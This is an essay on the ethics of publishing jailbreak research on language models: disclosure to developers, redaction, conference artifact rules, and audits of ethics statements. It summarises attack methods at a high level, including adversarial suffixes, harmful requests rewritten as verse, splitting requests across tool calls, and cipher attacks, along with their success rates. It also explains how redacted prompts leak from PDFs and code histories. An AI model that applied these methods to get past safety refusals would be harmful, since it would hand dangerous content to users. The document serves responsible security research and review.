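In July 2023, Andy Zou and colleagues published *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* with code that automatically generated strings of text to add to harmful requests to make models comply. They created the strings using downloadable models and found that some also worked on commercial chatbots. Before publishing, they shared preliminary results with OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic. They argued that full disclosure was right because the technique was simple and any determined team could discover it.

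The release let other researchers study and defend against the same attack. It also showed that blocking published prompts is not enough, since anyone with the code could generate new ones. But it is a poor precedent for releasing an attack today, because the chatbots of 2023 were much less capable and a successful jailbreak usually gave an attacker less help.

Bisconti and colleagues were more cautious with their poems in November 2025. They printed a harmless poem about baking a cake in place of the real ones, which they told WIRED were too dangerous to share (*Poems Can Trick AI Into Helping You Make a Nuclear Weapon*, 2025). They said they were being careful because writing such poems was "probably easier than one might think". They had contacted all the companies before publication, but only Anthropic had replied, according to eWeek's *AI’s Safety Barriers Undermined by Poetic Jailbreaks*.

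Withholding the poems made the study harder to check. Bisconti and colleagues put the success rate for Anthropic's models at 45–55% in the text, but list 10%, 35% and 45% in their table. Readers can see the discrepancy because both sets of figures are public, but nobody outside the team can repeat the test without the poems.

The team also described how its poems were structured and how it had a model turn 1,200 ordinary harmful requests into verse. The converted requests succeeded 43% of the time, compared with 8% for the originals. About a month later, Queiroz (2025) applied the method in Portuguese in *Adversarial versification in portuguese as a jailbreak operator in LLMs*. Wu and colleagues then included the Portuguese work among their 30 reusable attacks. Withholding the poems may have stopped people from copying them, but it probably could not have stopped the method from spreading,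 because the title of the team's paper gives away the main idea.

In July 2026, Liu and colleagues described an attack that hides a harmful request across several parts of an exchange with a model that can call outside software. On average, it succeeded for about 98% or more of requests in two sets of tests on six commercial models. The researchers told the affected companies before the deadline for replying to their conference reviewers. They wrote that they would not release attack scripts, full harmful outputs or prompts for particular test requests before appropriate disclosure and risk assessment.

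But the same paper prints several of the attack's prompt templates. Withholding the scripts therefore gives much less protection, because a programmer could write the missing code. Liu and colleagues had good reason to be more careful, because their own defence substantially reduced the attack's success on only three of the six models. On the other three, the attack still worked at least 84% of the time.

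The researchers also printed a chatbot's answer about making a bomb but blacked out the specific materials. The example adds little evidence beyond the success rates, and an answer on a harmless topic could have shown the format without any redaction.

The paper's reviewers at IEEE S&P do not mention the templates in their published summary. Their only listed concern is that the paper has too little discussion of limitations and future work, and they suggest more engineering to strengthen the attack. They may have discussed the templates privately, but the summary gives no reason why printing them was acceptable.

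### How redaction fails

A paper that omits every prompt can still describe its method well enough for readers to write their own. AI agents have made this much easier. Fang and colleagues' agents took an average of 28 minutes to turn a paper into a working attack. For eight of the 30 attacks, no usable code was available, so the agents worked from the paper alone.

Withholding code slows attackers down, but the effect varies widely between attacks. Fang and colleagues used agents to rebuild five attacks with and without the original authors' code. The average success rate was 86.3% with the code and 66.5% without it. The code added only about 5 percentage points for one simple attack but 49 for the most complicated one. The five attacks are not a typical sample, since Fang and colleagues chose some for their unusually large gains. The agents also copied prompts printed in the papers, so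 the experiment does not show how well redacting those prompts would have worked.

Wu and colleagues came closer to testing this by giving their system different parts of nine papers. Attacks built from a structured summary succeeded 54% of the time, and those built from a single background paragraph succeeded 32% of the time. These rates are worrying, but the target was GPT-4o, an older model. The researchers also did not compare these attacks with ones written without any source, so some of the 32% may reflect jailbreak methods the system could already produce without the papers.

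Redacted text can also remain in the published files. A black box drawn over text in a PDF may leave the words underneath, where a reader can copy them. Some preprint servers let readers download a paper's source files, including passages that the authors hid from the finished page. An online code repository normally keeps earlier versions, so a prompt deleted from the latest version is still available in the earlier ones.

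A team can test its redaction by asking a colleague who has never seen the attack to rebuild it from the draft. The colleague should work with a local AI agent and a downloaded model, so that no company receives the draft or the rebuilt prompts. If the colleague's version works nearly as well as the original, the team needs to cut more.

### USENIX's open-science rule

USENIX wants researchers to publish their artifacts, meaning the code, data and other materials behind a paper. This can conflict with its requirement that researchers consider how people might misuse their work. For the 2026 conference, every paper needed an open-science appendix that listed the artifacts or explained why any were missing. USENIX accepted several reasons for withholding artifacts, including the risk that people would use an attack before defences were in place.

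For 2027, USENIX recognises the same reason for withholding prompts, which it calls "adversarial risk". Authors who withhold prompts have to explain why in the open-science appendix, which is still mandatory, even if they skip the now-optional ethics appendix.

Under USENIX's call for artifacts for 2026, authors who wanted to withhold artifacts needed reviewers to approve their explanation. If the reviewers disagreed with it, the authors had to submit the artifacts or the conference would reject the paper. Authors also had to publish everything that was not sensitive, even if the same repository contained a dangerous prompt. For sensitive files, USENIX recommended permanent archives such as Zenodo, where researchers can request access.

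Reviewers can check material that the public never sees. For 2027, USENIX asks authors to submit even the artifacts they will not publish, if at all possible. Only the reviewers assigned to the paper may use them. A separate committee can test whether the code works and reproduces the results. In 2026, at least two of its members examined each artifact in confidence and could not keep any part of it. A paper could therefore earn a badge for reproducible results without making its attack code public.

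This arrangement depends on trust. Authors must share their files through anonymous links that do not track visitors, so they cannot log who opened a dangerous prompt. A reviewer may also discover that a paper reveals a flaw in their own employer's product. In one of Kohno and colleagues' hypothetical dilemmas, such a reviewer must choose between warning the employer and respecting the confidentiality of peer review. Lent and colleagues observe that authors might prevent the problem by planning to tell the company themselves.

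If a contract or law prevents authors from sharing the prompts, reviewers could choose 20 requests and ask another laboratory that has lawful access to test them. The conference chairs could pass on the results without revealing the authors' names. This would expose an attack that did not work at all, though it would not verify the whole study.

Researchers can publish a hash of the prompt file when they submit the paper. They should first add a long random string to the file so that nobody can use the hash to confirm a guess about its contents. If they release the file later, anyone can check that it is unchanged. The hash does not show that the prompts work.

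USENIX also lets authors keep an accepted paper private until the conference begins, which is next on 11 August 2027. That gives developers more time to fix the flaw, but the date does not depend on whether they have done so. A team that expects a fix to take longer should write a paper it would be willing to publish while the flaw remains unfixed.

### Choosing by severity and fix status

The table below suggests a default choice for each item. "Fixed" means that every developer whose model is known to have the flaw has made a change, and that retests show the attack works little better than a plain request for the same content. An attack that still works on one of three affected chatbots counts as unfixed.

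| Worst likely harm | Status | Attack description | Exact prompts | Attack code | Harmful outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rude or mildly offensive text | Unfixed | Publish | Delay until the embargo ends | Delay until the embargo ends | Quote short examples |
| Rude or mildly offensive text | Fixed | Publish | Publish | Publish | Publish with a warning |
| Threats, hate speech, fraud or self-harm advice | Unfixed | Give only the general type | Share with developers, reviewers and a few vetted researchers | Publish sampling and scoring; gate the rest | Publish ratings only |
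| Threats, hate speech, fraud or self-harm advice | Fixed | Publish | Gate until newer models also resist them | Publish without the prompts | Gate a small sample |
| Usable help with weapons or major cyberattacks | Unfixed | Say only that a flaw exists and what harm it allows | Share with developers and, if necessary, a government body | Publish scoring only | Withhold |
| Usable help with weapons or major cyberattacks | Fixed | Give only the general type | Withhold | Publish scoring only | Withhold |

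Severity should reflect what the attack can produce, even if the team only tested something milder. A universal jailbreak that a team tests on insults belongs in the bottom two rows if it also works for weapons instructions. The bottom row stays strict after a fix because the same method may work on another company's model, and a single success could do great damage.

A team can depart from these defaults if the prompt is already easy to find, because redacting it would inconvenience scientists without slowing attackers much. The team should still think carefully before adding code, because a program that can send a prompt thousands of times is more dangerous than a prompt that people copy by hand.

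The table lets a developer keep an attack out of print by refusing to fix it. The team can still name the chatbot, report the success rate and let other researchers confirm it through gated access. This puts less pressure on the company than publishing the prompt would, but it doesn't put users and other people at risk to punish the company's managers.

### The hypothetical study

The phrasing still works on the third developer's chatbot, so it counts as unfixed. The team tested it for hate speech and self-harm advice but not chemical weapons, so they do not know the most harmful output the phrasing can produce. The team asks the first developer, which has specialists who can check. If the developer replies that the phrasing never produced usable weapons instructions, even before the fix, the team uses the third row of the table.

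- **Description:** The paper explains that the attack changes the wording of a request, takes one message and requires no technical skill. It gives the success rates by chatbot and category of harm. This also allows the team to describe the attacker and the attack's practicality, as USENIX requires.
- **Prompts:** The team publishes the plain requests after removing any that might themselves help someone cause harm. It also publishes the two phrasings that did no better than plain requests on the downloaded model, provided they did no better on the commercial chatbots. The successful phrasing goes to the reviewers and to researchers whom the university's data office approves.
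- **Code:** The team publishes the programs that select requests, draw the sample for the annotators and calculate the margins of error. The program that inserts the successful phrasing and sends it is available only through the data office.
- **Outputs:** The team publishes the rating and length of each answer, without the text. Reviewers can read a random sample of the milder answers in the encrypted store.

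The team then tests its redaction. On the downloaded model, the original phrasing works for 24 of 60 mild requests. A colleague who has never seen that phrasing spends an afternoon with the draft and writes a version that works for 21. The draft clearly reveals too much, so the team removes an example and two sentences about why the phrasing works. It gives the new draft to a different colleague, because the first now knows the technique. The second colleague's version works for five requests, compared with three for the plain wording, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

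If a colleague tries and fails to recover the phrasing from the paper, this shows that the paper no longer reveals it to casual readers, though a determined attacker might still succeed. The team repeats the check on its conference slides, because speakers often explain a method more clearly than they did in the paper.

The January deadline for the 2027 USENIX conference passed before the team reported the flaw, so the team has to follow the 2028 rules once they appear. In the meantime, it plans to review the restrictions every six months. If the third developer fixes its chatbot and the phrasing also fails on newer models, the team will publish the phrasing. If someone else posts the same phrasing first, the team will alert all four developers that day and share its own version with other scientists.

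## What published studies report about their ethics

The hypothetical team has replaced its most dangerous requests, limited its annotators' hours and withheld a working phrasing, but readers will know this only if the team reports it. Many authors write very little about such precautions. Three groups of researchers have audited papers on AI security or computer security in general, counting how often the authors discuss ethics, report flaws or explain how they limited harm.

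### Three audits

Lent and colleagues examined 80 peer-reviewed papers on the security of language-processing systems. They searched the online library of the Association for Computational Linguistics for "security" together with names of common attack types, and chose 60 papers from 2019 to 2023 and 20 from 2024. They looked for an ethics section in each paper, then read the parts where authors often discuss ethics, then searched the whole text for forms of the word "ethic". They found no discussion of ethics in 41 papers (51%).

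A similar search for words such as "disclose" and "contact" found no paper that reported coordinated disclosure. Readers could not get usable code for 36% of the papers, because the authors had not published any, the link no longer worked or the repository contained only a description. Some of those authors may have had good reason to withhold an attack, so the 36% is not necessarily all due to neglect.

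Only 37% of the papers mentioned misuse. Some researchers who proposed defences claimed that their work carried no risk, while others warned that attackers could study a published defence to get around it.

The sample seems reasonably complete for the conferences it covers. A separate citation search found about 200 relevant papers there, including 70 of the 80. But Lent and colleagues excluded papers that had not passed peer review, where many new attacks first appear.

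Sri Ramulu and colleagues read all 1,154 papers from the 2024 editions of USENIX Security, IEEE S&P, ACM CCS and NDSS. Three researchers coded the first 30 papers together. Two of them then coded papers independently in batches of 30, meeting after each batch to resolve questions. After the first 460 papers, a single researcher coded each remaining paper, and the lead author checked a random tenth of the total.

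In a review of 1,154 papers, 839 (73%) had no discussion of ethics. Of the other 315, 270 had a dedicated ethics section. Only 36 papers named the Menlo Report, although 251 contained reasoning that matched at least one of its principles. Vulnerability disclosure was discussed in 257 papers and fairness in 18, which suggests that researchers seldom ask who bears the burdens of their work.

Papers discussed ethics and mentioned review boards far more often when they involved human subjects. Of the 116 papers with human subjects, 102 discussed ethics and all but 17 mentioned approval by a review board. Of the 1,038 without human subjects, about a fifth discussed ethics and 52 (5%) mentioned a board. Most jailbreak studies would fall into the second group.

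The 2026 version of *Recognition Without Mitigation*, by Happe and Cito, is the audit closest to red-teaming. They examined 54 papers on AI agents for penetration testing (attacking a computer system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses). Researchers recognised the dual use of their work in 57% of the papers, but reported a concrete step to reduce the danger in only 15%. In nine studies, researchers bypassed a model's safeguards, and none reported the bypass to the developer.

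Nine papers are too few to establish a general rate. Even if they were a random sample of such studies, the true share of researchers who report a bypass could be as high as 28%. Some may also have used a trick they thought too familiar to report, such as telling the model that the attack was authorised. Still, the gap between 57% and 15% is large enough to show that many authors in this field name a danger without describing anything they did about it.

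| | Language-processing security | Four security conferences | AI penetration testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers | 80, from 2019 to 2024 | 1,154, all from 2024 | 54 |
| Discussion of ethics or danger | 49% discuss ethics; 37% mention misuse | 27% discuss ethics | 57% recognise dual use |
| Reporting of flaws | None | 257 papers mention it | None of the nine that bypassed safeguards |
| Other result | 36% have no usable public code | 5% of papers without human subjects mention a review board | 15% report a concrete mitigation |

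### Why the percentages cannot be compared

The table is not good evidence that researchers who study language models think about ethics almost twice as often as other security researchers, because the two samples cover different kinds of papers. Lent and colleagues looked only for papers about attacks on language systems and defences against them. The four conferences also publish work on mathematical proofs, faster encryption and better ways of finding bugs, where there may have been little to discuss. A fair comparison would need attack papers from both groups.

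The reported share depends on the counting method, even for the same conferences in the same year. Hantke and colleagues used a program to search the 2024 papers for ethics-related terms taken from sections with "ethic" in the heading. The program found such terms in 22.3% of papers, compared with the 27.3% that human readers found, a difference of nearly 60 papers out of 1,154. They treat the program's count only as background because it depends so much on the list of terms.

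The auditors also use terms differently. Lent and colleagues coded dual use separately from misuse and found no paper that discussed dual use, while Happe and Cito's figure for a neighbouring field was 57%. Much of the gap probably comes from the definitions, since a warning that criminals could use a tool might count as "misuse" in one audit and "dual use" in the other.

In their audit, Sri Ramulu and colleagues found 159 papers that weighed or reduced risks in relation to benefits. They call this the most common ethical topic, but they also criticise the field for discussing it too little. Both descriptions are fair, because 159 is a large share of the papers that discuss ethics but only 14% of all the papers audited.

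The disclosure figures have the most serious problem, because readers can't judge whether 257 is a good number without knowing how many of the 1,154 teams found a flaw that somebody could fix. If 300 did, most of them reported it, but if 600 did, most either didn't report it or left the report out of the paper.

### When there was nobody to notify

None of the 80 language-processing papers reported disclosure, but many of the researchers attacked models that they had trained themselves or downloaded. Two of the most common targets were BERT and RoBERTa, older language models from Google and Meta that anyone can run on a local machine. A researcher who trains a small model, attacks it and deletes it has no outside developer to notify.

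BERT and RoBERTa are harder cases. The companies that built them still exist and many people still use the models, so Lent and colleagues consider them possible candidates for disclosure. But a developer cannot repair copies already downloaded. For models like these, Lent and colleagues recommend a reasonable effort, such as posting a notice on the site that hosts the model or writing to its developers.

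This explanation does not cover every paper. Some researchers attacked commercial models, including OpenAI's, but did not say whether they had told the company. Telling the company is possible. Lent and colleagues point to a 2024 study by Carlini and others, who reported a flaw to OpenAI and published after the company had responded and reduced the risk.

Reviewers in this field like experiments that cover many models, and a program can attack 30 as easily as three, but disclosure takes a separate conversation with each developer. A team that adds models to strengthen its results should therefore allow time for those conversations or test fewer models.

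### Silence and conduct

A paper without an ethics statement may come from a careful team. Sri Ramulu and colleagues also interviewed 24 security researchers, and many described decisions that readers would never see. One had consulted network operators, lawyers and senior colleagues before scanning large parts of the internet. Another had wanted to recreate sophisticated cyberattacks but could not see how to do so ethically on a university network. Several had abandoned ideas, so those ideas would not appear in an audit of published papers.

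Authors have ordinary reasons to leave out details about ethics. Space is short, reviewers may not ask, and a team may see making an experiment safer as part of doing it properly. Some of the papers without a dedicated ethics section explained their ethical choices throughout the description of the method.

The interviews are weaker evidence than the audit in one respect, because everyone interviewed had agreed to talk about ethics. They probably cared about it more than most researchers do, and people tend to describe their own conduct favorably. The interviews show that some researchers take ethical care without reporting it, but they can't establish how many of the 839 papers that reported none involved such care.

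A good ethics statement does not prove that the research was ethical either. One experienced reviewer told Sri Ramulu and colleagues that reviewers can judge only whether authors address the ethical issues in writing, not whether they did the research ethically. The audits have the same limit, because they examined only papers, not laboratories, emails or contracts.

### What jailbreak papers report

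There appears to be no audit of jailbreak papers alone. Individual papers show how much authors' practices vary, but a few examples cannot establish how common each practice is.

Some researchers explain why they notified nobody. In *ADVERSA* (2026), a study of how safeguards hold up over several turns of conversation, the author did not contact Anthropic, Google or OpenAI because the successful attacks used widely known ways of framing a request. The author also withheld the exact prompts because they could help people misuse the models. These decisions are hard to reconcile, because if the wording is useful enough to attackers to keep secret, developers would probably find it useful too, and sending it would have taken little time.

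*REPRO* (2026), which presents a system that automatically improves attack prompts, states that the researchers did not notify the affected companies before submitting the paper. It offers to send them the attacks, dates and model versions on request. This openness helps readers, but a company can ask for the details only if it knows the paper exists. The researchers also released the program and its starting prompts but withheld most of the attacks it found, so a stranger could use it to look for new attacks before a developer had heard of the program.

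Other researchers do notify developers. *Automated jailbreak attack targeting multiple defense strategies* (2026) reports that its authors wrote to the safety teams of OpenAI, Google, DeepSeek and Anthropic on 21 January 2026, which each company could confirm or deny. In the same statement, the researchers write that they kept strictly to the providers' terms of service, but Davidson and colleagues had found that all four companies' terms, as of November 2025, would prohibit this kind of testing. Unless the team had special permission, which it should have mentioned, the claim is probably wrong, and a reviewer who knew the terms could have questioned it.

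An ethics statement can also reveal problems on the developers' side. *Arbitrary Cipher Attacks Against Large Language Models Do Not Require Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes reports sent to OpenAI and Google on 20 May 2026. OpenAI replied within days and received a full transcript. Google replied to neither of the two reports it was sent. For Anthropic's models, the team eventually wrote to individual safety researchers whose addresses it had found on their papers. Those researchers promised to pass the report on. The statement also contains a puzzling sentence about not releasing the findings "for now", which the team may have written for reviewers and forgotten to update.

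The clearest example is *Whisper Leak* (2025), which studies a different kind of flaw, a way to learn about people's conversations with a chatbot by watching their encrypted internet traffic. The researchers notified 28 providers in June 2025 and delayed publication until November. They report that OpenAI and xAI fixed the problem in August, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October, and that some other providers declined to act and some never answered. Readers can check most of this and can see that several services were still exposed. Jailbreak researchers could report just as much, though they would usually have to say that a provider had reduced the problem rather than fixed it.

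### Whether mandatory sections change what researchers do

If authors leave out their reasoning because nobody asks for it, conferences can require it, as NeurIPS did in 2020 with its broader-impact requirement. Ashurst, Hine and colleagues (2021), in *AI Ethics Statements*, collected the statements from all 1,898 accepted papers. About 90% of authors did more than state that the requirement did not apply to them. The average statement was 169 words long, and authors wrote more about benefits than about harms.

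The rule clearly got researchers to write impact statements, but it is less clear that they gave them much thought. Abuhamad and Rheault (2020), in *Like a Researcher Stating Broader Impact For the Very First Time*, surveyed 50 researchers, 37 of whom had submitted papers to the conference. Most of those 37 had spent less than two hours on the statement, and more than three-quarters believed it had played no part in the decision on their paper. The survey was small and voluntary, but two hours of writing at the end of a project can rarely change how the researchers ran it.

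There is slightly better evidence that an ethics review can change a paper. *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (2021) reports that NeurIPS reviewers sent 13 technically strong papers to ethics advisers in 2020. The conference rejected four and accepted seven on the condition that their authors revise the impact section or remove problematic data. Removing data changes what the public receives, but revising the section may change only the wording. In both cases, people who could affect the decision applied the pressure, and the requirement to write a statement would not have had this effect by itself.

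Hantke and colleagues report that when USENIX first required security papers to include an ethics section, for its 2025 conference, it rejected more than 20% of submissions in the first round, mainly because the section was missing. Authors then learned to include one. A former conference chair told the interviewers that nearly everyone hated the rule, and another senior researcher compared it to strict password requirements, which led people to reuse passwords.

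Some authors did benefit. One interviewee had thought more about ethics for that submission than for any other conference and now uses the same reasoning as a starting point for new papers. This is one person's account, but it describes a change in conduct if the reasoning affects how the person designs the next study. It also suggests that a mandatory ethics section may improve the following year's study rather than the one it describes.

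Nobody seems to have measured whether a rule requiring an ethics section changes how researchers behave. Counting ethics sections cannot show this once every paper must have one, which is why Hantke and colleagues ended their keyword count in 2024. USENIX required the section for 2025 and 2026 and made it optional for 2027, so a better study could compare jailbreak papers from those years with papers from a conference whose rules stayed the same. It could measure things that authors cannot improve by rewriting a paragraph, such as when developers received each report. Developers would have to share those dates, and the comparison would have to account for new reporting channels that opened in the same period.

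### How to read an ethics statement

Until somebody does that study, reviewers have to judge each statement on its merits. Suppose the hypothetical team submitted this one:

> We followed established ethical guidelines and responsibly disclosed our findings to the relevant vendors. Malicious actors could misuse our method, but we believe the benefits of raising awareness outweigh the risks.

Every sentence might be true, but the paragraph would fit unchanged in almost any other jailbreak paper. It contains no date, company or number, so a reviewer cannot tell what would make it false. The team names a danger, then asserts that it is acceptable, and never mentions the annotators.

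The same team could have written this:

> Two developers agreed to our tests. A third did not answer, so we sent its chatbot 450 requests instead of 3,000. Those requests broke its terms of service. We replaced 40 requests about chemical weapons because none of us could judge the answers. Six annotators each rated 800 outputs, for at most two hours a day, and could skip any of them without losing pay. On 3 March 2027 we reported the successful phrasing to these three developers and to a fourth that had refused our tests. Two have since greatly reduced the problem. The third has not replied and its chatbot remains vulnerable, so we are withholding the phrasing, though attackers may still discover it.

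This version has 114 words, fewer than the average NeurIPS statement. A reviewer may disagree with the decision to break the third developer's terms, but can see what the team did and argue about it. The team also admits the breach and the remaining danger, both of which count against it and are seldom volunteered by researchers who are only trying to satisfy a rule.

A reviewer should compare the ethics statement with the rest of the paper. If the researchers write that they withheld their prompts, the appendix should not contain templates that serve the same purpose. If they paid annotators, the method section should explain how many outputs each person read. The reviewer should also check when the developer was notified, since a report sent the evening before the submission deadline gave the developer no time to act.

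A dishonest author or a language model can invent specific details, so when a claim matters, reviewers can ask for evidence, such as a developer's acknowledgement with the names removed, through the conference's anonymous messaging system. Two senior researchers suggested to Hantke and colleagues that authors submit their ethics-board documents with the paper, as they already do with code. Reviewers could then check whether the board had received an accurate description of the study, something the reviewers of the Linux kernel paper found out too late.

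The length of an ethics statement is a poor guide to its quality. A researcher who attacked an old model on a local machine, hired nobody and produced only mild insults could explain that in two sentences, and a reviewer who demanded a page would only make them add padding. Reviewers can also be wrong about the facts. One researcher told Sri Ramulu and colleagues that an apparently American reviewer had objected to a study on the assumption that students share rooms, which they don't at the researcher's university. A reviewer who finds a statement thin should therefore ask the researchers a specific question before recommending rejection, such as "Which developers did you contact, and when?" A team that contacted developers can usually answer that in a few minutes.
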